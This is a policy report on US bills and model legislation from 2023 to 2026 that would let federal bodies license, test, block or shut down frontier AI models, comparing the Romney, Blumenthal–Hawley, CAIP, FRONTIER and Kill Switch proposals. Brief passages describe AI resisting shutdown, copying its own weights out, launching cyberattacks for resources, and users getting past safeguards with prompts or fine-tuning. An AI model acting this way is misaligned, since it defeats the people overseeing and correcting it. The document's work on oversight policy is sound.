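# US Bills and Model Legislation That Would Let the Federal Government Halt Frontier AI Models, 2023–2026

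## What it means for the government to halt a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. Between 2023 and 2026, members of the US Congress and one advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, drafted laws that would give a federal body a halt power, meaning legal authority to stop, suspend or restrict a frontier model's training, release or use. Some drafts would require the developer to get permission first. Others would leave developers alone until an official found a danger or something had already gone wrong. One would stop all advanced development immediately and let it restart under new rules.

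### What there is to stop

A model starts out as a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the network and keeps adjusting the weights until the outputs become useful. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes weights as parameters that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons, and so determine how an input becomes an output. Once training ends, the weights are for practical purposes the model. They are stored in a very large file that anyone can copy and anyone with enough hardware can run. Running a trained model to get answers from it is called inference.

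Developers release a model after building it, if they release it at all. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Lending the model to an outside tester does not count as deploying it.

A company's own staff can use a model internally, for instance to write code, both before and after its release. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a restricted release to Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems by itself. A law that applies only to release would not cover a model like that while it stayed inside the company.

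Most people who use a frontier model never have a copy of it. They send their question to a data centre, where machines controlled by the developer or a cloud company run the model (a process called inference) and send back an answer. Whoever controls those machines can cut off one account or all of them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large providers to maintain the ability to stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The model's weights stay in storage under any of these measures, and the bill would require the company to preserve them after a shutdown order.

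Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and share it, and the developer can't remotely stop them. A government could order the developer to take the file off its website, but existing copies would remain. It could also outlaw using those copies, but it would have to find them to enforce the ban. A halt on a model with public weights therefore has to come before release to have much effect. In March 2023, someone put the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network, within about a week of Meta offering them only to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept circulating.

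### Training compute and the 10^26 line

To separate frontier models from others, most legislators have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The most common threshold is 10^26 operations in total. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in ordinary training work, would take about 3,200 years to reach it. Ten thousand such chips would take 116 days at peak speed, and in practice at least twice that, because chips seldom sustain more than half their peak speed during training.

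A rule of thumb connects the figure to the size of a model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The factor of six comes from the operations each weight needs per token, which are about two to produce the network's output and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weight. A model with one trillion weights would cross 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

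The number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order used it to decide which developers had to report to the government, and CSIS traces the compute thresholds in later US bills to that order. The European Union set a lower threshold of 10^25.

Compute is attractive to drafters because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins, when nobody can yet know what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and as training methods improve, the same 10^26 operations produce a more capable model. Drafters must also decide which compute to count, because developers now do a lot of work on a model after the original run. The FRONTIER Act also counts the compute used in this later work, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement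 learning (training by reward). The AI Kill Switch Act instead covers systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

### Five forms of halt power

Under a licensing law, a developer must submit an application with evidence and cannot proceed until an official approves it, even if the official simply fails to act. The licence can cover training, release or both, and the agency can usually revoke it later. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the newest proposal of this kind. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it in *The strongest AI bills yet* as a full licensing regime in which no advanced model could be released without approval.

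Licensing and testing laws can both bar a model's release, but they differ in what lifts the bar. A licence requires a government official to decide that the model may be released, whereas a pure testing law requires only that the developer complete the test. The official learns what the model can do but does not have to vouch for it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would place such a testing programme under the Secretary of Energy.

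Emergency orders reverse the default, so developers may train and release models unless the government acts to stop them. An official may use this power only if there is a trigger, meaning a fact or finding that the law requires first. In the FRONTIER Act, the trigger is a finding by the Secretary of Commerce that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm need not have happened yet, so the finding is a prediction, and a developer may well dispute it.

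Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order a shutdown only after determining that an incident of a listed kind took place, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down. That should be easier to establish than a forecast, but it means waiting for the first incident. People use "kill switch" both for a company's technical ability to turn its model off and for the government's authority to order it. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required companies to have the technical ability. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. The AI Kill Switch Act includes both the requirement and the government's authority.

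A general moratorium requires no finding about any particular model. Congress itself imposes the halt on every developer above some threshold until a stated event occurs. In the bill that Sanders and Casar summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the halt lasts until a federal regulator is operating with rules and review procedures in place.

Actual bills combine these forms. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose a moratorium, then require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the government block a release and issue emergency orders to halt a model.

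### How a grounding works

Regulators already stop dangerous products at short notice, and the best-known case is in aviation. On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. On 13 March, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX in the United States.

The FAA acted on a fairly thin finding. Satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities to the Indonesian one, and the agency concluded that the two crashes might have a shared cause. It did not yet know what the cause was, and the law did not require it to. Under federal statute, when the head of the FAA believes that an air safety emergency requires immediate action, the head can issue an order at once, with or without notice, but the agency must begin a proper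 proceeding immediately.

So the FAA issues the order first, and the argument comes afterward. For the 737 MAX, the FAA used public rule-making. It published the changes it planned to require in August 2020, took comments on them, and lifted the ban in November, twenty months after imposing it. A company whose own certificate the FAA suspends can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, in a process closer to a trial. The company has 48 hours to contest the claim that there is an emergency. The Board must rule on that point within five days and settle the whole appeal within 60 days. A federal court of appeals can then set an FAA order aside, though it will accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

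The two emergency AI bills follow this sequence. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act describes a short order on a preliminary determination, a longer one on a written finding, a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and then review in the federal courts in Washington. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same 48 hours and five days, but the company's petition goes to the department that issued the order.

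A new type of airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, so the FAA had years of files on the 737 MAX when the second one crashed. No Act of Congress requires a certificate for an AI model, so an official deciding whether to issue an emergency order might start with much less information than the FAA did.

### From a framework to a statute

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. It receives a number, with H.R. for the House and S. for the Senate, and goes to one or more committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page, for example, lists the bill as H.R. 9925, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July 2026. Most bills get no further. If a committee takes one up, it may hold hearings and amend the text before voting on whether to send it to the full chamber for a vote. In the Senate,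 most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to agree to end debate, which in practice means votes from both parties. Both chambers must pass identical text before the bill goes to the President, who signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

S. 4214, a related bill that would halt the construction of new data centres but not any model, illustrates these stages. Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) page divides the path to a signature into seven steps. The bill completed the first two, introduction and referral, on 25 March 2026, and the page lists no later actions. Bills commonly stop at this stage. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selection of AI bills as of June, shows only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on sexual images published without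 consent. A few bills had passed one chamber, and nearly all the rest were listed as "Introduced".

A bill also lapses if it has not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. A sponsor who wants to try again must start over with a new bill in the next Congress. Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024, for example, and it lapsed with the 118th Congress a few weeks later. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

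Several of the proposals never became bills. A framework describes what a law should do but doesn't include the legal text. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Hawley published one in September 2023, and Romney and three colleagues published another in April 2024. A discussion draft includes the legal text, but its writers circulate it for comment before introducing a bill, and it can change a great deal in between. The newsletter Policy Gradients traces the FRONTIER Act to the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. The introduced bill takes up one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The press can also make drafts public at an earlier stage. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described one that Senate negotiators were working on in September. Model legislation, such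 as the Center for AI Policy's draft, is also a complete draft law, but an outside group writes it, and it has no standing in Congress until a member adopts it.

Press releases make these distinctions less clear. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September 2026, announced a bill that was still "forthcoming". The bill had no number yet when the two sponsors unveiled it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

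In order of date, the proposals are these:

| Date | Proposal | Author | Deciding body | Form of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Framework for a US AI Act | Sens. Blumenthal and Hawley | New independent oversight body | Licence |
| April 2024 | Framework on extreme AI risks | Sens. Romney, Reed, Moran and King | New or existing agency, left open | Licence |
| April 2024 | Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act (model legislation) | Center for AI Policy | New federal administration for frontier AI | Permit; emergency order |
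| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, S. 5616 | Sen. Romney and colleagues | AI Safety Review Office, Commerce Department | Licence |
| 29 September 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Sen. Hawley | Secretary of Energy | Bar on release until testing |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Secretary of Commerce | Emergency order |
| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Reps. Lieu and Moran | Secretary of Homeland Security | Shutdown order after an incident |
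| 23 September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Moratorium, then approval before release |
| By 4 December 2026 | FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Trahan | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Power to block dangerous models |
| Week to 4 December 2026 | MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Licence |
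| Week to 4 December 2026 | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Secretary of Commerce | Power to block release; emergency order |

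## Senators' licensing proposals, 2023 and 2024

Licensing appealed to senators who thought Congress had acted too late on social media. By the time members saw the harm, the platforms were widely used and their owners could afford to fight any new rule. Under a licensing system, a company must show its precautions before it goes ahead, so the government doesn't have to spot a danger, prove it, and then try to restrict a product that millions of people already use.

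Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). He thought the agency should set the licensing threshold by what a model can do, such as help create a new biological agent, rather than by training compute. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Lindsey Graham favoured barring any AI program from operating without the agency's certificate.

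### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired that subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. On 8 September 2023 they published a short framework for a law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts five pillars in the framework: licensing, liability, national security, transparency and consumer protection.

The single paragraph on licensing in the copy on the U.S. Senate website covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, and companies whose models serve high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Both groups would have to register with a new independent oversight body. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and Congress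 might let state attorneys general enforce the law alongside it.

The senators did not settle what the licence would permit. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) took it as a limit on who could work on models like GPT-4 at all, which would require the government to decide before training began. At a hearing on the framework four days after its launch, Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether a company would need a licence to train a model, sell it, or use it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). He compared it to the FAA's certificate for a new Boeing. Under this approach, a developer might have to tell the agency when a training run began and ended, but would not need permission for it.

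William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave a practical reason for regulating deployment rather than training. He said developers can train a model in a data centre anywhere in the world, so a country that restricts training will mostly drive it abroad. But he also pointed out that even a very large model fits on a big USB drive, which is a problem for deployment licences too. Ossoff asked how anyone could know who was loading a trained model onto a machine that wasn't even online. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, replied that nobody could fully know, and that he feared the surveillance it would take to try. A deployment licence therefore depends on the developer keeping its weights from leaking, and both 2024 proposals would add security standards to prevent leaks.

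Altman had wanted an agency that could take a licence away, but Blumenthal and Hawley's framework contains no rule on suspending or revoking one. A company that dropped its testing programme would presumably be in breach, since the licence depends on maintaining it, but the senators did not say whether the company would then have to stop training, withdraw its models or just pay a fine. Because the licence was for companies, revocation could mean withdrawing a company's harmless models along with the dangerous one, and an agency might well hesitate to use it. GPT-4 had been on the market for six months by then, so the framework did cover models already in use, but it had no procedure for recalling them.

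Hartzog mainly objected to what the law would demand of companies. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that were necessary but easy for industry to turn into box-checking, and he wanted lawmakers to ask first whether some systems should exist at all. Most of the framework's licence conditions are open to this criticism, because a developer could run every required programme conscientiously and still produce a dangerous model. The text sets no level of danger at which the oversight body should refuse a licence.

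Anna Lenhart, a researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, told WIRED that she doubted one body could have the expertise to oversee AI in cars, health care and housing. At the hearing, Smith proposed keeping existing regulators in charge of their own fields (the Food and Drug Administration would still approve drugs) and requiring a licence only for frontier models and the riskiest uses. This would partly address Lenhart's concern, but the new body would still have to oversee facial recognition and any other uses classed as high-risk.

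Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) noted that Blumenthal wanted a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. The two senators introduced no licensing bill that year. Their September 2025 bill, described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), relies on testing instead of licensing.

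### The Romney–Reed–Moran–King framework

Four other senators, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King, proposed a narrower framework. They described it in a U.S. Senate letter (2024), dated 16 April, to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues who worked with him on AI. The framework covers only the risk that a model helps someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators left bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs to other bills.

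The senators concede in their letter that much of the dangerous knowledge is already online, where a determined person with some training can find it. They argue that a capable model would gather it in one place and explain it to people without that training, so more people could do harm. For evidence they relied mostly on official warnings and a few early experiments. In one, a researcher tricked a chatbot into giving instructions for a dirty bomb. He admitted that the first answers contained only widely available information, though further questions got more precise ones. The evidence at the time was mixed. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did not produce significantly more workable plans with a chatbot than with the internet alone. But RAND had tested the chatbots of 2023, and the senators were writing rules for later models.

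The framework covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, describes these as models "yet to be developed". Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4, the example in the earlier framework, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. So the four senators' plan would not have covered any model then on the market.

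Under the framework, companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and heavy use to the oversight body and know who their customers were, especially foreign ones. A developer would have to notify the body before starting a training run, but the government would have no power to refuse the run. The Center for AI Policy's model act, from the same month, goes further by requiring permits. During development, the framework would also require the developer to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft.

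A developer would need a government licence to release a model, and the evaluation could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Licences would come in tiers. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, which would let anyone download it, while a riskier model might be released only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form. The tiers are sensible because a developer can cut off the users of a model it hosts but can't recall published weights.

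The senators did not choose an agency. They listed four candidates:

- a new interagency body modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security;
- the Commerce Department, which already sets technical standards and controls exports;
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and is used to handling nuclear secrets;
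- a new agency.

Like the licence in the earlier framework, this one has no revocation procedure. If a licensed model proved more dangerous than it had appeared in evaluation, the oversight body would have no stated power to withdraw it.

The senators asked for comments by 17 May, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a California nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI smarter than people, replied that day. MIRI welcomed the framework but thought it missed half of the problem, because all four of the framework's risks involve a person misusing a model. MIRI also worried about loss of control, where a model does harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as by launching a cyberattack to get more resources or copying its own weights out of the company. That could happen during training or internal use, before anyone has applied for a licence, so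 MIRI wanted evaluations throughout development.

MIRI also wanted outside auditors to test the models, so that laboratories would not be "grading their own homework". It expected the 10^26 threshold to go out of date quickly, because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability was halving about every eight months. At that pace, matching a model that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take only about 6 × 10^24 by December 2026, four halvings later, and a fixed threshold would miss the newer model. MIRI proposed letting the regulator itself adjust the threshold.

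### S. 5616 and the end of the licence

On 19 December 2024 the four senators and a fifth, the Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which does not contain the word "license." They had spent the months in between collecting comments from the industry and others.

The Senate bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days. An Under Secretary with national security experience, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would lead it. Eight other agencies, including the Energy Department and the National Security Agency, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more, making it somewhat interagency, like CFIUS. The Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. The bill authorises $50 million to carry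 this out.

A covered model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, is either general-purpose or built for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities, and "is accessible to users in the United States". The last condition is odd in a bill about review before release, since a model awaiting review may have no users outside the company. It was presumably meant to cover models that US users would be able to reach. The Commerce Secretary would recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them, so the bill does not include MIRI's adjustable threshold.

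The Under Secretary would have a year to design a standard evaluation, which Senator Hassan's office calls a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The developer would run it and submit the results with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The evaluation compares the model with a baseline, defined as what a person could do towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without access to any covered model. This is a reasonable way to find out what a new model adds, but the baseline includes everything people can do with models below the threshold. As those models improve, a covered model will seem to add less.

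The Under Secretary may open a review but doesn't have to. A review must finish within 90 days of the Under Secretary accepting the developer's notice, but the bill sets no deadline for accepting it. The reviewers score the developer's results against a standard rubric and can ask for more material. The Under Secretary may then prohibit deployment if the model is found to pose insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer must receive the decision and an explanation within five days of the end of the review.

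A developer that gets a refusal can fix the model and ask for a second review, which the office must prioritize and finish in another 90 days. The developer can also appeal to the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". A company that lost both reviews and then appealed could wait about nine months. The Secretary is the Under Secretary's superior and would have no standard to apply, so a well-connected company might win an appeal that the evidence didn't support. The bill doesn't mention the courts at this stage, though a developer could probably still sue under the general law on agency decisions.

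Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations, such as skipping the evaluation, would bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a federal court to enforce the law.

| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
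| Before training | Notice to the oversight body | No notice |
| Before release | Evaluation and licence | Developer's own test, then notice; the office may review |
| If officials do nothing | The model stays unreleased | No express bar on release |
| Kinds of permission | Tiers, from vetted customers to open source | None; the office can only prohibit |
| Hardware | Sellers and cloud companies report large purchases and use, and vet customers | They vet foreign customers; owners of the largest data centres report name and location |
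| Agency | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Penalties | None stated | Up to ten years in prison; up to $1 million a day |

The biggest change is in what happens when officials do nothing. Under a licence, a developer can't release a model until officials approve it. S. 5616 instead gives the government a veto, expressly banning release only if the Under Secretary has already prohibited the model. The bill doesn't require developers to wait out the 90 days, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation, which might fill the gap. Senator Hassan's office says that the bill ensures a "presumption of approval", a phrase that isn't in the text but describes the effect fairly well.

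The drafters also rejected MIRI's position on loss of control. The Under Secretary could not require the evaluation to test for anything beyond the five named risks. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so internal use would not be reviewed. The office would study unforeseen risks and report on them to Congress every two years. The bill also did not require outside auditors. The House discussion draft of June 2026 revived that idea and would have the government license auditors and require large developers to hire them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

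S. 5616 would let the Under Secretary prohibit a model only on the basis of a review, which begins when someone gives notice that they want to deploy it. If the office allowed a model and users found a way around its safeguards a year later, the Under Secretary could not reopen the case. MIRI had warned that safeguards were likely to fail in this way, since further training can cheaply remove a model's safety training and users can often get past it with clever prompts.

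Senator Hassan's office describes the reviews in S. 5616 as similar to those of CFIUS, but the bill has no equivalent of the government's power to undo a completed foreign purchase that the parties never submitted for CFIUS review. President Trump used that power in August 2020, when he ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American assets of an app that it had bought in 2017 and merged into TikTok.

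### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

The standard objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already dominate the market. An application costs a start-up about as much as it costs Microsoft, which already has a large legal staff. Over time the big companies also get to know the regulator, supply its experts and shape its idea of what makes a model safe. The heads of OpenAI and Microsoft were among the early supporters of a licence, which strengthened the objection.

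At the September 2023 hearing, Dally said he wanted academics and entrepreneurs with a good idea to be able to build and release models without "huge barriers", and he warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few powerful firms. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, because it sells chips and gains from having many customers. But Smith, whose company would have had little trouble getting a licence, agreed that Congress should not make licences so hard to get that only a few big companies could get one.

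Blumenthal and Hawley addressed only part of this. They proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, to stop companies from capturing it or hiring its people away. Such rules might keep the regulator honest, but they would not lower the cost of applying. The framework also has no size threshold, so a small firm selling facial recognition would need a licence just as OpenAI would.

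Romney and his colleagues had a better answer in the 10^26 threshold. The ten thousand H100 chips in the earlier example, running at half their peak speed, would need about 232 days to reach it, or some 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $110 million. A company that can spend that much can afford to run a government test. Start-ups and university laboratories below the threshold would have no duties as developers. S. 5616 would also let the government's AI Safety Institute offer developers technical help. The time limit on reviews would protect a young company with one product, which can't survive an open-ended delay.

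The senators also wrote into both texts that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". In the bill, this appears in a "sense of Congress" clause, which expresses an opinion and is not binding, so a start-up could not use it to challenge a refusal. The bill also dropped the tiers. They might have helped a newcomer whose model was too risky to publish openly but safe enough for vetted customers.

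The objection is therefore much stronger against the 2023 framework than against S. 5616. It still applies to S. 5616 because the entrant that matters most for competition is the one trying to catch up with the leaders, and that company has to cross the threshold. Waiting three months could be a greater burden for it than the test. The big companies' enthusiasm for licensing has also faded. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, when he called for a licensing agency. This weakens the suspicion that licensing was mainly a plan by the incumbents to keep rivals out, although Washington's mood had also changed and Altman may have just followed it.

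A threshold also protects small developers only while it stays high. MIRI wanted to lower it as training methods improved, so that the law would keep covering models of the same capability. Each cut would bring in companies with less money, which would find the cost of the test and the wait harder to bear.

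## The Center for AI Policy's model act

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington advocacy group that lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks from AI, proposed that regulation begin at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the senators' threshold. It first posted its model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), on 11 March 2024, as a companion to one part of an action plan by Gladstone AI, a company that the State Department had hired to study the risks. CAIP formally announced the bill on 9 April, a week before Romney and his colleagues sent their letter.

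CAIP wrote a full statute, while the senators had published outlines. It would require permits before both training and release, and it would let the government stop models that already had permits, a power missing from both frameworks and from S. 5616. In CAIP's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the danger, so the government has to be ready to step in quickly during an emergency.

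A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would run the system. The President would appoint its Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2024), a newsletter post that goes through the draft section by section, describes strict rules for senior staff. These staff could not own AI stocks, could not have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz worried about staff moving between the agency and the companies, but he thought these rules might be too harsh. They would shut out many of the people who know the models best. The agency could offer 150% of normal base pay for many posts, which is still far less than a leading AI company pays.

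### Four tiers

The draft sorts models into four tiers by how much concern they raise:

| Tier | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those below 10^24 operations in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those at or above 10^24 that fit no higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop at 80% on any listed benchmark |
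| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Hold separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months | Meet deployment requirements that the agency would write within 30 months |

Some of the models that companies were giving away at the time fell below the 10^24 threshold, and others fell above it. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, which had 70 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 8 × 10^23 operations, so it would have been a low-concern model. Meta released Llama 3 nine days after CAIP's announcement. The larger version also had 70 billion weights, but Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^24 operations by the same rule.

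Mowshowitz supported the general approach but thought the threshold was too low. At the chip rental prices assumed earlier, 10^24 operations cost about $1.1 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. But the medium tier requires little more than registration and a monthly test. The low threshold matters mostly because of the consequences for a model that does well on one of those tests.

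A model qualifies for the high-concern tier if it is at or very near the frontier, even if nobody has found it dangerous, on the theory that the newest models pose threats nobody fully understands yet. Because the tier moves with the frontier, it doesn't go out of date as a fixed numerical threshold would. But some models will always be in the tier, however safe they turn out to be.

The top tier is close to a ban. In writing the requirements, the agency would consider whether a model's architecture is fundamentally safe, whether mathematical proofs show that it is robustly aligned (that it reliably does what people intend), and whether it is inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, replicate by itself, or speed up science enough to threaten national security. Mowshowitz answered no to all of these for any model powerful enough to belong in the tier, though he left a little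 room for a future method of proof or a better architecture. He objected that CAIP had let the agency decide where the tier begins, which could put the threshold far too high or far too low, but he didn't object to having a limit that nobody may exceed.

### One model's path to a permit

Suppose a start-up in 2024 plans to train a general-purpose model with 70 billion weights on 12 trillion tokens. The run would take about 5 × 10^24 operations, or nearly four months on a thousand H100 chips at half their peak speed. The model would be well short of the frontier, so it would start in the medium tier.

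The company must register its plan with the agency before training begins. It has to state who is doing the training, the most compute it will use, where the chips are (including any cloud service), the model's purpose, and its final benchmark scores. Mowshowitz found the last item weird because there is no model to test yet. CAIP may have wanted a forecast, because a developer's record of predicting what its models can do counts later.

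The company then starts training without needing anyone's permission and tests the model every month. On the third test, the model scores 82% on one of the listed benchmarks. Because the score is above 80%, the company must stop training and report the result, and the model moves into the high tier. These steps don't require an official to examine the model, make a finding or issue an order.

An automatic stop is fast and hard to dispute. But it relies on a test that the developer runs itself, and a benchmark score is only a rough sign of danger. Scores also rise over time, so much cheaper models would eventually reach a level that only the leading models could reach in 2024, and a growing number of harmless models would trigger the stop.

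To continue, the start-up needs one permit for its particular collection of chips, another to train this model, and a third to possess the weights. It will need a fourth to deploy the finished model to a specified set of users. It must apply again if it later adds substantially to the hardware, changes the model or reaches a different group of users. A training permit covers only the features in the application, and Mowshowitz could not tell what counted as a feature. He thought the four stages made sense in principle, since each carries its own risks, but he doubted that an agency would approve trivial changes easily and scrutinize dangerous ones.

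The agency scores each application. For the training permit, the start-up describes the greatest capabilities it intends the model to have and explains why they would be safe. It gives a theory of how the capabilities will develop and a plan for what to do if the theory is wrong, up to a full halt. It also provides a compute budget and schedule, says how it will stop intruders and keep the model from escaping during training, and specifies who in the company and the government will learn what, and when. The score also depends on the start-up's insurance, incident-reporting plan, reputation and ability to forecast capabilities. The start-up may score badly on forecasting because its model has just done something its registration didn't predict.

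A panel of human "AI Judges" then decides on the application. The Administrator appoints the judges, the agency picks three at random for each application, and private technical evaluators help them. The panel has 60 days, although the draft allows for the possibility that the agency won't have the staff to meet the deadline. The panel can approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit or a cap on compute.

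If the panel approves with conditions, the start-up can finish its last month of training, but it must then apply for permission to deploy the model. The application must include evidence that the model is robustly aligned, a way to trace its use, a plan for monitoring it and shutting it down, and an assessment of whether it could spread by itself or help someone build a weapon. If both reviews take the full 60 days, the start-up will have spent about four months waiting for permission, as long as it spent training the model.

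A company that loses can appeal to a standing board, which may reconsider the whole case, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. He argued that criminal law gives defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake, whereas here the worst mistake is approving a dangerous model, and appeals give the developer several chances to get one approved. His objection is fair when applied to the final decision, but an appeal does little harm while it is pending, because under a permit system the model stays stopped until someone approves it.

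### Scores, reputation and open weights

The scoring drew criticism, much of it from Mowshowitz. The draft lists what the judges should consider but doesn't say how much each item counts or what total is enough. A company could spend millions preparing a model, do as well as it could on every item, and still not know whether it would be allowed to proceed. Mowshowitz wanted more of the items to be pass-or-fail requirements.

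He objected most to letting the judges weigh an applicant's reputation. If they can do that, nobody is entitled to a permit just for following the rules, and an administration could refuse one to a company whose owner had annoyed it. He gave Elon Musk as an example. Newcomers have no reputation, so the concern that licensing favors incumbents is stronger here than under S. 5616.

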